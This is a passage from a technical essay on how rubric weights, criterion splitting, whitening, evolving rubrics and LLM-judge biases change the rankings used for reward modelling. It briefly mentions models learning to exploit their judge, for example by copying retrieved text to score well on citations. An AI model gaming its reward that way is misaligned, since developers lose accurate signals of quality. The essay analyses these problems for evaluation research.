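Decision analysts call such a range a weight stability interval. *Weight stability intervals in multicriteria decision aid* (Mareschal, 1988) introduced these intervals for the PROMETHEE methods, according to *Weight Stability Intervals in Multicriteria* (Barberis and Ródenas, 2014). With a fixed set of options, PROMETHEE II's final score is also a weighted sum, so the algebra is the same. The interval for a whole ranking is the overlap of the intervals for its pairs. The order C, A, B holds when the source is worth more than 0 points, which keeps C above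 A, and less than 3, which keeps A above B.

Analysts usually state weights as shares of the total. Correctness starts with 5 of 11 points, or 45%, and the tie comes at 4 of 10, or 40%. The other four weights keep their proportions to one another, so the drop from 45% to 40% is the same change as the drop from 5 points to 4.

A report that gives only these single-weight intervals can make a pair's order look more stable than it is, because they leave out the effect of changing several weights at once. A stays ahead of B if the correctness weight alone is cut by almost 20%, if the source or caveat weight alone is raised by almost 50%, or if the structure weight alone is cut by almost any amount. But the previous test showed that a change of about 10% in all five weights at once reverses the order.

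Mareschal and Wolters (1995) computed the smallest change of weights that would put a given option first. For B, this change is 3 points in total. Taking 3 points from correctness, for instance, brings B level with C. Any smaller total change leaves C ahead, because moving a weight by one point changes the gap between two responses by at most one point. No set of positive weights can put A first, since C dominates it.

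### Graded verdicts

All four tests also work when the judge grades each criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominance now means a grade at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The running counts become running totals of the grades, and the proof doesn't change. For the limit on errors, multiply each criterion's weight by the difference between the two grades. P is the sum of these products over the criteria where the leader has the higher grade, and N is the sum over those where the rival does. Changing one weight by a point now changes the gap by the difference between the two grades on that criterion.

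In Belton and Gear's example, used earlier to show how a copy can reverse an order, B's leads over A add up to 9 points with equal weights and raw scores, and A's only lead, on criterion 2, is 8. B therefore stays ahead if each weight is off by less than a factor of √(9/8), or about 1.06. This 6% margin is about half the 12.5% increase needed to reverse the order by changing only criterion 2's weight.

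With graded verdicts, the choice of spacing between grades can also change the result. As Foster and colleagues point out, dominance doesn't depend on the spacing, because a higher grade stays higher however someone stretches the scale. Running totals do, since two partly met criteria equal one fully met criterion if "partly met" counts as 0.5, but not if it counts as 0.3.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, solved for a single weight in a large test of AI agents. The agents rebuilt 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides, and a judge model graded each slide on text (20 points), semantic structure (30), layout (15), editability (25) and visual detail (10). Each agent did the whole set twice, once by writing code directly and once with a specialised set of tools. For GPT-5.5 running in the coding tool Codex, the specialised tools raised the average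 score by 3.2 points. They gained 7.0% of the available points on the other four criteria together and lost 8.3% of those for editability. If editability has a share e of the rubric and the other four split the rest in their present proportions, the gain and the loss cancel when

7.0 × (1 − e) = 8.3 × e

which gives 45.8% before rounding, far above the 25% in the rubric. In another coding tool, Claude Code, the same model did worse with the specialised tools, and that result reverses only if editability falls below 7.2 points. For the model MiniMax-M3 the crossing comes at 25.3, almost exactly at the written weight. That sounds alarming, but the two ways of working differed by only 0.04 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +0.7. There was no established preference to lose.

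### The space of weights

The tests all have a common geometry. A set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension for each criterion. The weights that tie two responses form a flat surface through that space, a plane when there are three criteria. For A and B, it is

w₁ + w₄ = w₂ + w₃ + w₅

The weights at which responses A and B receive equal total scores form a surface. A leads on one side of it and B on the other, so a preference survives a change of weights when the old and new weights lie on the same side. If one response scores at least as high as the other on every criterion and higher on at least one, it leads under any set of positive weights.

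A slice in which only correctness and the source vary, while the other three criteria keep their points, is easier to picture than all five dimensions. In this slice, the surface for A and B is the line where correctness is worth 2 points more than the source, and the surface for C and B is the line where correctness is worth 2 points. These lines create three regions. The ranking is C, A, B where correctness is worth more than the source plus 2 points, B, C, A where correctness is worth less than 2 points, and C, B, A in between. The written weights, 5 for correctness and 2 for the source, lie in the first region, one point from its edge. The other three rankings never occur in this slice because they all put A above C.

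A larger group has many more boundaries. A rollout group of 16 responses has 120 pairs, and each pair in which neither response dominates the other adds one boundary to the weight space. The written weights are therefore likely to lie close to some boundary, even if a small change in them would not displace the best response.

Because the boundaries are flat, two experts who disagree about the weights but both put C above B can settle on any compromise between their weightings without changing that order. Flat boundaries also mean that exact checks take little computation. Within any region with flat sides, a response's smallest lead occurs at a corner, so checking the corners is enough, as Foster and colleagues show. If any weights are possible, each corner puts all the weight on one criterion, and checking the corners amounts to checking for dominance. If only the order of the weights is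 known, the corners put all the weight on the first criterion, split it equally between the first two, split it equally among the first three, and so on, which gives the running counts. When the constraints are too complicated for this, analysts can draw weights at random and count the reversals.

### How stable are national rankings?

Foster and colleagues applied their method to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which in the version they use is an equally weighted average of scores for health, education and standard of living. In the 2004 data, Australia leads Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland leads Canada by the same amount. Australia is ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no weighting can reverse that order. Ireland is ahead of Canada on education and standard of living but 0.037 behind on health, so a heavy enough weight on health reverses their order.

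To measure how heavy, they leave part of the weight as it is and let the rest, a share e, go to any component or mixture of components. Let a be the leader's present margin and b the largest margin the rival could have under any weights. The order survives as long as (1 − e)a is at least e × b, which holds up to

e = a / (a + b)

This is 14% for Ireland over Canada and only 28% for Iceland over the United States, although its gap of 0.012 is twice as large.

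With yes-or-no verdicts, b is 1 whenever the rival meets any criterion that the leader misses, because all the weight could move to that criterion. A's margin over B is 1/11, so the measure is 1/12, or 8%. For C over B it is 3/14, or 21%. Except in cases of dominance, the measure then depends only on the gap between the scores, so it is the same for a lead of 20 points to 10 as for one of 55 to 45. The limit on errors in every weight differs between these two leads. Foster and colleagues' measure suits an author who fears having badly undervalued one criterion, while the limit on errors suits one who thinks all the points are slightly off.

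Across all 177 countries, 69.7% of pairs keep their order under every possible weighting, and about 92% keep it when a quarter of the weight can move. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of 45 pairs do so under every weighting, and 20 of 45 when a quarter of the weight can move. The overall figure is high partly because countries with good health tend to have good education and high incomes. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the share of robust comparisons to this kind of positive association. The top ten are all strong on every component, so their order depends on small differences in opposite directions. One model's responses to one prompt probably resemble the top ten more than the whole list.

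### The case that weights hardly matter

Psychologists and statisticians have long argued that the exact weights in a weighted sum make little difference. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews the evidence. In one study, people predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with an average of 0.51 for weighted sums with random weights and 0.60 for equal weights. Weights fitted to one part of the data and tested on another reached 0.57, and the best possible weights would have reached 0.69. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it, and that almost any sensible weights are adequate for combining it.

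The mathematical argument goes back to Samuel Wilks's 1938 paper *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) summarises the theorem as showing that, with enough correlated variables, virtually any combination of them gives the same prediction. Wainer adds that the variables must be positively correlated and each scored so that higher is better. What they have in common then accumulates in every weighted sum, while their individual variations largely cancel out.

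Wainer also calculates the expected loss from using equal weights when the variables are uncorrelated and the true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. The published figure for k variables is k/96 of the variance, but the derivation omits a factor of 2. The correct figure is k/48, which is still modest at about 6% of the variance for three variables.

A rubric meets the condition about direction, because its author decides what counts as good. Nothing guarantees the positive correlation. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated variables, X and Y. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although each reverses the weights of the other. If X and Y are equally spread out and have a correlation r, the correlation between the two sums is

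(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When X and Y are jointly normal, this also determines how often the two sums disagree about which of two options is better:

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two sums | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

Adding criteria makes a preference more likely to survive a change of weights only if the criteria are correlated. For example, one weighting of twelve criteria might double the weights of one half, while another doubles the weights of the other half. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the two weighted sums still have a correlation of 0.80. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.96.

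Even when two sets of weights produce highly correlated scores, they order many pairs differently. A correlation of 0.80 is a good result for predicting grades across a class, but it puts one pair in five in the opposite order. A developer who turns rubric scores into preference pairs would get the opposite label for each of those pairs.

The argument is weakest for the options that are hardest to choose between. If we remove every dominated option, each remaining option beats every other on at least one criterion and loses to it on another, unless the two have identical scores. With only two criteria, the ranking of the remaining options on one is therefore the exact reverse of their ranking on the other, however strongly the criteria were correlated before the removal.

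Dawes describes a case from the 1970s in which the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, but policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets and gave the three criteria equal weight. The winner had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, so replacing the standard bullet was right under any weights. But Dawes notes that eight bullets were undominated on stopping power and risk of harm, and the choice among them depended on the weights.

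## What happens when a criterion is added, removed or split?

Adding a criterion can reverse a preference that no change of weights could reverse. Response C dominates response A on the rubric's five criteria, so no set of positive weights puts A ahead. But if the rubric's author adds "mentions side effects", worth 3 points, and only A meets it, A leads by 9 to 8.

The arithmetic below keeps the old verdicts fixed, but a judge that reads all the criteria in one prompt may change some of those verdicts when a criterion is added, removed or split.

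### Adding and removing

A new criterion can reverse the order of two responses only if it favours the lower-scoring one and is worth more than the leader's margin. For example, a 2-point criterion that only B met overturned A's one-point lead. A criterion that both responses meet does not change their order.

Deleting a criterion reverses a pair only if the leader alone meets that criterion and it is worth more than the leader's margin. Without correctness, B beats A 5 to 1 and beats C 5 to 3. Deleting structure leaves A and B tied, and deleting any of the other three criteria widens A's lead.

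In a rollout group of 16 responses, a yes-or-no criterion that k responses meet distinguishes the two responses in k × (16 − k) of the 120 pairs. That is 64 pairs if half the responses meet it, 15 if all but one do, and none if all do. Criteria that divide a group most evenly can therefore reorder the most pairs.

A long list of criteria also limits how much any one of them can count. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) cites a calculation that, on the analytic hierarchy process's scale from 1 to 9, a single criterion can have at most 75% of the weight among four criteria and 50% among ten. Rubrics with points from 1 to 10 have a similar limit. If correctness is worth 10 points and eleven minor criteria are worth 1 point each, a wrong answer that meets all the minor criteria beats a correct answer that meets none of them by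 11 to 10.

### A criterion on which everything ties

Mazurek and Calvo list a type of rank reversal that can occur when a criterion on which all the options score the same is removed. They attribute the point to an earlier review and illustrate it with three options that score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. After the tied criterion is removed and the remaining weights are increased to compensate, the scores become 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

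A weighted sum cannot do this if the remaining weights all grow in the same proportion. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the tied criterion has weight t. It contributes nothing to the difference between two options. Removing it and rescaling means dividing every other weight by 1 − t, which gives

new difference = old difference / (1 − t)

Removing the tied criterion and rescaling the remaining weights widens every gap between scores by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The first option's lead of 0.05 could only have widened. If the tied criterion had a weight of 0.2 and gave each option an equal share, the correct new scores would be 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10.

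The order reverses only if something else changes too. People may reweigh the remaining criteria and arrive at different ratios, or an author may rescale the weights in some other way. Suppose the five-criterion rubric had a sixth criterion, worth 6 points, that both A and B met. The author deletes it and, to keep the total at 17, adds 1.2 points to each of the other five. B gains more than A because it meets three of those criteria and A meets two, so B now leads by 8.6 points to 8.4.

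Rankings based on average scores over several prompts can reverse even when the remaining criteria are rescaled proportionally. If model X leads model Y by 0.20 on one prompt and trails by 0.25 on another, Y is ahead overall. Deleting criteria on which the models tie, and which carry half the points on the first prompt, doubles X's lead there to 0.40 and puts X ahead overall.

### Splitting a criterion

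Suppose the author splits "gives a source" into two criteria, "names a source" and "links to it". B and C meet both, and A meets neither.

| Version of the source criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion worth 2 points | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Two criteria worth 2 points each | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Two criteria worth 1 point each | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Two 2-point criteria for sourcing put B ahead of A, although neither response has changed and the author may not have meant sourcing to count for more. The range computed earlier for a single weight also shows how many copies of a criterion it takes to reverse a pair. A stays above B while sourcing is worth less than 3 points in total, so one extra copy reverses them. C stays above B while the caveat is worth less than 5, so that pair reverses only when the rubric includes the caveat criterion three times.

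Dividing the original points between the parts avoids double counting, but the ranking can still change because the parts can receive different verdicts. If the old criterion required both a name and a link, a response with only a name got nothing. After the split, it gets 1 point for the name. This new scoring rule may well be fairer.

When every criterion has equal weight, splitting a criterion always gives more weight to what it measures. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative response scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

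### People overweight what they split

An author could simply divide a criterion's points among its parts. Experiments suggest that people don't divide them enough.

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives. The researchers varied the number of attributes from three to six, so some objectives were described in more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed objectives. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgments. They suggest that detail makes an objective more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

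Alam, Islam and Biswal (1994) also found the splitting bias when people used the analytic hierarchy process to choose a school, and showed that it could change the ranking. Marttunen and colleagues report that all five experiments on the bias in their review found that splitting changed the weights, and that warning people about the bias did not reliably remove it.

One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little, as Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. Suppose someone wants 60% of the weight on accuracy and 40% on sourcing, but moves only halfway there from an equal split. With two criteria, this person starts at 50–50 and ends at 55–45. If sourcing is split into two criteria, each of the three starts at a third, and the person ends with 47% on accuracy and 53% on sourcing,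 giving less weight to the topic they consider more important.

The size of the bias in any one person is less certain. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the averages of large groups don't describe individuals. Averages tend towards equal weights, so the average weight of a topic with two of the three attributes will tend towards two-thirds of the total, even if the group's members disagree widely. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. A fixed discount for every split criterion would therefore overcorrect some rubric authors' weights.

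Another approach is to weight the broad topics first and then divide each topic's weight among its criteria. Splitting a criterion then can't increase its topic's total weight unless the author revises the topic weights. But people seem reluctant to give a topic a very high or very low weight, so a criterion with a topic to itself can end up with more weight than it deserves. Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found signs of this distortion. Some analysts try to reduce it by hiding the detailed criteria until people have weighted the topics.

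### Overlap in generated rubrics

Language models that write rubrics often split a criterion into near-duplicates without anyone intending it. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that most examples in existing rubric datasets had at least seven criteria. When they randomly deleted one to three criteria from the training data and retrained a reward model, its accuracy stayed within 0.42 points of 95.65%. They take this as evidence that the criteria are redundant. It is weaker evidence that deleting criteria would leave rankings based on weighted sums unchanged, because retraining lets a model adapt to the shorter list, and average accuracy can stay steady when reversals in opposite directions offset each other.

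Some methods split criteria on purpose. The method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with eight sample responses to a prompt. If more than two of them meet a criterion, it counts as too broad to tell them apart, and a language model splits it into finer ones. On one benchmark, this raised the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20. The broad criterion stays in the rubric with the finer ones, and a language model then filters out criteria that overlap. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can go too far and produce criteria that reflect quirks of the sample responses.

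### Merging and fixed budgets

Merging overlapping criteria is the simplest remedy, but it assumes they describe the same property. "States the adult dose" and "states the child's dose" look alike, but a response can get one right and the other wrong. If a judge requires every part of the merged criterion, that response gets no credit for the dose it got right.

Merging criteria can also make a rubric look better than it is. When Aich and colleagues merged criteria in 60 expert-written rubrics, the average relevance of the remaining criteria rose, and it rose further as they merged more. They warn that merging can inflate any quality measure that averages relevance over criteria.

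A rubric can instead keep its overlapping criteria and cap their combined weight. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, do this in the benchmark MBABench-2.0, which has 129 criteria in 12 categories. Finance experts gave each category a fixed share of the score. The 36 formatting criteria together count for 9.5% of the score, and the 3 accuracy criteria count for 19%. If every criterion had equal weight, formatting would count for 28% and accuracy for 2%.

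Under this scheme, splitting a formatting criterion takes weight only from other formatting criteria, so the problem remains within that category. Suppose two equally important formatting criteria share 10% of the total weight. If the author splits one into two criteria, each rated as important as the original, their combined weight is 6.7%, up from 5%, and the other criterion falls to 3.3%.

Fixed budgets depend on the experts having chosen the right shares and on the categories not overlapping. They can also give too little weight to an important criterion in a category with many criteria. The only criterion under "Purpose & Scope" carries 2% of the score, about eight times as much as the average formatting criterion.

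Budgets also create an exception to the rule about tied criteria. In MBABench-2.0, 36 criteria apply only to some tasks. When one doesn't apply, its weight is shared among the others in its category. Leaving out a criterion on named ranges, for example, raises the weight of one on dates from 2.94% to 3.21%, while weights in other categories stay the same. Because only one category is rescaled, the change can reverse the order of a pair that tied on the missing criterion.

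Suppose the rubric for A and B groups source and caveat in an "evidence" category with a third 2-point criterion, "gives dates", that both responses meet. A leads by 8 to 7. If the rubric's author drops "gives dates" but keeps the category at 6 points, source and caveat rise to 3 points each, and B leads by 7 to 6.

### Whitening weights

Shen and colleagues discount overlapping criteria automatically. Their method looks at how the verdicts vary together across many responses, which it records in a covariance matrix, Σ. Whitening is a transformation that turns correlated variables into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. The method gives each transformed variable the same weight. Translated back to the original criteria, the weights are proportional to

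Σ^(−1/2) × **1**

where **1** is a list of ones. Nobody has to label which responses are better.

If three criteria have equal variance, two of them have a correlation of r, and the third is uncorrelated with both, then the third gets a weight of 1 and the other two each get 1/√(1 + r).

| Correlation r | Each overlapping criterion | Both together | Unrelated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
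| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Almost 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The discount is only partial, since two near-copies still count 1.41 times as much as one criterion, and four would count twice as much. Exact copies have no whitening weights because their covariance matrix has no inverse, so the overlap filter has to catch them first.

Whitening assumes that a higher score on any criterion indicates a better response and that no criterion dominates. Shen and colleagues argue that weights from a language model work well only when one criterion clearly dominates and the model can identify it, which they consider unusual in open-ended tasks. But many questions have a correct answer. Whitening ignores the 5 points that a rubric's author gave to correctness, and may give it less weight than tone.

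The mathematical argument concerns correlation between the criteria's errors, but the method estimates correlation between their scores. Good criteria can have correlated scores because they all detect quality. Suppose two criteria each identify the better of two responses 90% of the time, with independent errors, and a third does so 51% of the time. Whitening the errors gives each good criterion about 1.67 times the weight of the poor one, while whitening the scores gives each about 0.8 times its weight.

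In an extreme case, whitening can remove correctness from the score. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, correctness, source, caveat and structure, and half of all responses meet each one. The last three are uncorrelated, but correctness has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them, perhaps because careful responses tend to be right. Whitening then gives correctness a weight of zero and the other three equal weights, so a wrong answer with a source, a caveat and a clear structure would get full marks.

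A criterion's variance also affects its weight. If two criteria are uncorrelated, one that 95% of responses meet gets 2.3 times the weight of one that half of them meet. The extra weight might suit a safety requirement that responses rarely violate, but a trivial formatting rule met just as often would get it too.

### Rubrics that change during training

Some developers change the rubric during training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model that searches for information and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes an initial set of criteria for each question. These criteria stay in use throughout training, and at every step the language model reads the latest group of responses and adds more. Some of the new criteria reward strengths that the list doesn't yet cover, and others penalise faults such as copying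 retrieved text word for word to score well on citations.

To keep the list short, the software deletes criteria on which all responses tie. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top ones, up to a fixed number.

Deleting the ties doesn't affect the order within a group, for the reason given earlier, but cutting the list to a fixed length can. With yes-or-no verdicts, the standard deviation is highest when half the responses meet a criterion, so the rule favours the criteria that separate the most pairs of responses. If 15 of 16 responses avoid a dangerous dose, a criterion about that dose ranks below one about style that divides the group in half. The one dangerous response may then go unpenalised unless the initial criteria also cover the dose.

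When the rubric changes between steps, scores from those steps are no longer on the same scale. Under the original rubric, A scores 6/11, or 0.55, and B scores 5/11, or 0.45. Adding a 3-point criterion that neither meets lowers A's score to 6/14, or 0.43. A beats B under either rubric, but A's new score is lower than B's old one. Anyone who builds preference pairs from scores saved at different steps could label the worse response as the better one.

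The average score can also fall while the model improves. Once every response in a group gives a source, the criterion for giving one no longer separates them and is dropped. C's score then falls from 8/11 (0.73) to 6/9 (0.67), because the two points it earned for its source are removed from both its total and the maximum. GRPO compares responses only within a group, where all are scored with the same rubric, so this doesn't distort the comparison, but it does make a graph of average reward over time hard to interpret.

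Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training did not necessarily mean better results on separate benchmarks. This may be because the criteria changed during training, so the same score could mean different things at different times, though a model can also learn to exploit its judge. To compare versions of a model fairly, a developer has to grade their responses against the same criteria. On a fixed set of benchmarks, Shao and colleagues found that average performance was up to 2 points lower when they trained with only the initial criteria than when they let the criteria change, and the gap widened as training went on. Changing the rubric seems to have helped the model learn, even though it made the training scores a poor measure of progress.

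## Does the judge follow the weights written in the rubric?

The calculations so far have assumed that a criterion worth 5 points counts five times as much as a criterion worth 1. That is true when a judge returns an accurate yes or no on each criterion and software adds up the points. Many judges work differently. Some read the whole rubric and return a single rating, so any weighing happens inside the model. Others return a continuous score for each criterion, and a criterion whose scores vary widely affects the total more than its points suggest. In both cases, a criterion's effective weight, its actual influence on how the responses rank, can differ from the number in the rubric.

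### One rating for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues compare the usual weighted sum, which they call explicit aggregation, with implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the prompt, the response and the full list of criteria and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Each criterion carries a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. Explicit aggregation converts these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, while in implicit aggregation the judge gets the labels without the numbers. The judge's instructions are to consider the criteria "holistically" and to give a lower score to a response that violates several of them. They don't specify how many optional criteria make up for an essential one.

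Implicit aggregation did slightly better than explicit aggregation in training. A summary of Gunjal and colleagues on the website Paper Notes gives the trained models 31.2 with implicit and 29.7 with explicit aggregation on HealthBench, and 37.6 and 36.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figures may come from a different version of the paper, because the implicit method is 22% above a judge that saw no rubric in the summary, whereas the paper reports a gain of up to 31%.

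The importance labels may have had little effect. When Gunjal and colleagues left them out, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% when they were included. The judge may have ignored the labels, or it may have inferred from the wording of the criteria which ones mattered. It did use the criteria themselves. In about 3,000 pairs of a clinician-approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy, judges of every size preferred the better answer more often with the rubric than without it.

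*Rubrics as Rewards* doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because its explicit version also depends on four hand-picked weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison by applying different rules to identically worded medical criteria. After training, a second model graded the responses on physician-written criteria not used in training. The model trained on the weighted sum scored 26.0 and the one trained on a single holistic rating scored 36.7, both below the untrained model's 54.1. Changing the weights in the sum made little difference, giving a score of 25.3. In science, the holistic rating recovered at most 3.2 points.

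If the holistic judge had been adding up the rubric's points, it should have produced much the same model as the weighted sum. It seems to have applied a different rule that worked better in medicine, possibly because a holistic judge can treat a missed emergency as decisive, while a sum lets minor advice make up for it. Departing from the written weights is therefore not always a fault, but a developer who wants particular trade-offs can't rely on a holistic judge to apply them.

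### How much of the overall verdict comes from the criteria

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's overall verdicts follow from its criterion scores at all. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a chatbot comparison site, in which a judge compares each response with a baseline model's. In their version, the judge rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the subject, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

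They then fitted a weighted sum of the five criterion scores to the overall verdicts. The fit uses whichever weights best reproduce the verdicts, which makes this a lenient test of the judge. They also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them differently. The table shows how much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained under the better of the two formulas.

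| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The flexible formula explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variation than the weighted sum, so the judges were not simply using a slightly more complicated rule. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the best fixed weights explained at most about 10% of the variation.

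These figures don't directly measure whether judges follow written weights, because the rubric had none. The prompt invited the judge to weigh the criteria differently for each subject, and a single set of fitted weights can't explain those adjustments. The software also recorded a tie whenever it couldn't extract an answer, which adds noise. All four judges are old by the standards of late 2026. But if a judge had mostly combined its own five scores, even with somewhat different weights for code and essays, much less than 90% should have been left unexplained.

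The unexplained variation almost disappears once the benchmark converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarize each competitor's wins and losses in one number. The criterion ratings then account for 99.8% of the variation in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judge's inconsistency. Averaging over hundreds of questions would have a similar effect. A leaderboard can therefore look orderly even if the verdicts on single pairs, which developers use as preference labels, have little to do with the rubric.

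### When separate criteria get the same score

Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges barely distinguished the criteria. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, because a stronger model tends to write answers that are both more correct and more complete. But completeness and conciseness should sometimes conflict, and a rubric that lists five qualities is misleading if the judge measures something close to a single quality.

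Criterion collapse of this kind makes a rubric look more robust than it is. If two criteria, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.93, the formula given earlier implies that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.99. The two weightings then rank only about 4% of pairs differently, compared with 20% if the criteria were uncorrelated. A developer who reweights the stored scores would see little change in the ranking and might conclude that it is robust to the choice of weights. But the ranking is stable because the judge gave nearly the same score on every criterion, and reweighting those scores can't recover distinctions the judge didn't make.

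Grading one criterion per call, the obvious remedy, had a limited effect in Feuer and colleagues' tests. The raw scores changed sharply, but the order of the models stayed the same.

### The order of the prompt

A graded criterion usually lists options, such as descriptions of what earns each score from 1 to 5. The order of that list carries no information about the response, but it changes the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges grade responses from four benchmarks with the options listed from 1 to 5, then in other orders. Listing them from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark, and shuffling them changed 19% to 28%. Reversing the list changed 32% to 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numerals 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's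 scores. Most of these changes were probably a single point, since the average change over all responses was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the options so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. Because the direction of the bias depends on the model, no single layout suits every judge.

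The order of the criteria also matters if the judge scores several in one prompt. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of six criteria for short stories and four for summaries, and found that a criterion's score depended on its position in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest gap between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

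A shift that raises every response's score equally doesn't change a ranking unless the ranking mixes scores from different layouts. On a scale from 1 to 5, a shift of 0.80 is a fifth of the range. If correctness were a graded criterion worth 5 points, that fifth would be one point, which is response A's entire lead over response B.

Order effects aren't uniform, however. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, first with the score options in one fixed order and then with scores averaged over ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since a fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores and averaging gives fractions.

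Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, but averaging over different orders did more. Where human ratings were available, averaging over ten orders brought the scores closer to them, and three orders achieved 70% of that improvement. Repeating the same order ten times achieved only 8%. So although majority votes over identical prompts can make verdicts more consistent, they do little to reduce a bias that comes from the prompt itself.

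### Reward gain

A judge that scores each criterion separately doesn't have to combine them, but its scores may still differ in strength. Software can often read the probabilities that a judge model assigns to "Yes" and "No", which gives a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the "Yes" probability minus the logarithm of the "No" probability. This score is zero when the judge is evenly split and rises as the judge becomes more confident that the response meets the criterion.

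They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that truly meet it minus the average for those that don't. Let m be 1 if a response truly meets the criterion and 0 if not, let a be the average score for responses that don't meet it, and let g be the gain. Any score can then be written as

score = a + g × m + e

where e is the residual, the amount by which this score differs from the judge's usual score for a response of that kind. When we compare two responses, a cancels. If the criterion has weight w and only one response meets it, that response gains w × g on average. The effective weight is therefore the written weight multiplied by the reward gain.

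The gains can be very unequal. With Mistral-7B as the judge, they averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. If two criteria had the same points, but one's gain was a standard deviation above the average and the other's was a standard deviation below, the first would have about 2.5 times the effective weight of the second. Some of this spread is chance, because Fan and colleagues define each gain over the few responses to a single prompt.

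For yes-or-no verdicts, scored 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", the gain is the share of qualifying responses that the judge passes minus the share of non-qualifying responses that it passes. A perfect judge has a gain of 1 on every criterion. Mistral-7B averaged 0.71.

Suppose a judge applying the five-criterion rubric has trouble checking correctness. It passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a gain of 0.6. On each of the other four criteria, it passes 95% of the responses that meet the criterion and 5% of those that don't, a gain of 0.9.

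| Criterion | Written points | Gain | Effective weight | Truly met by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | A |
| Source | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | B |
| Caveat | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | B |
| Structure | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | A |
| Tone | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | B |

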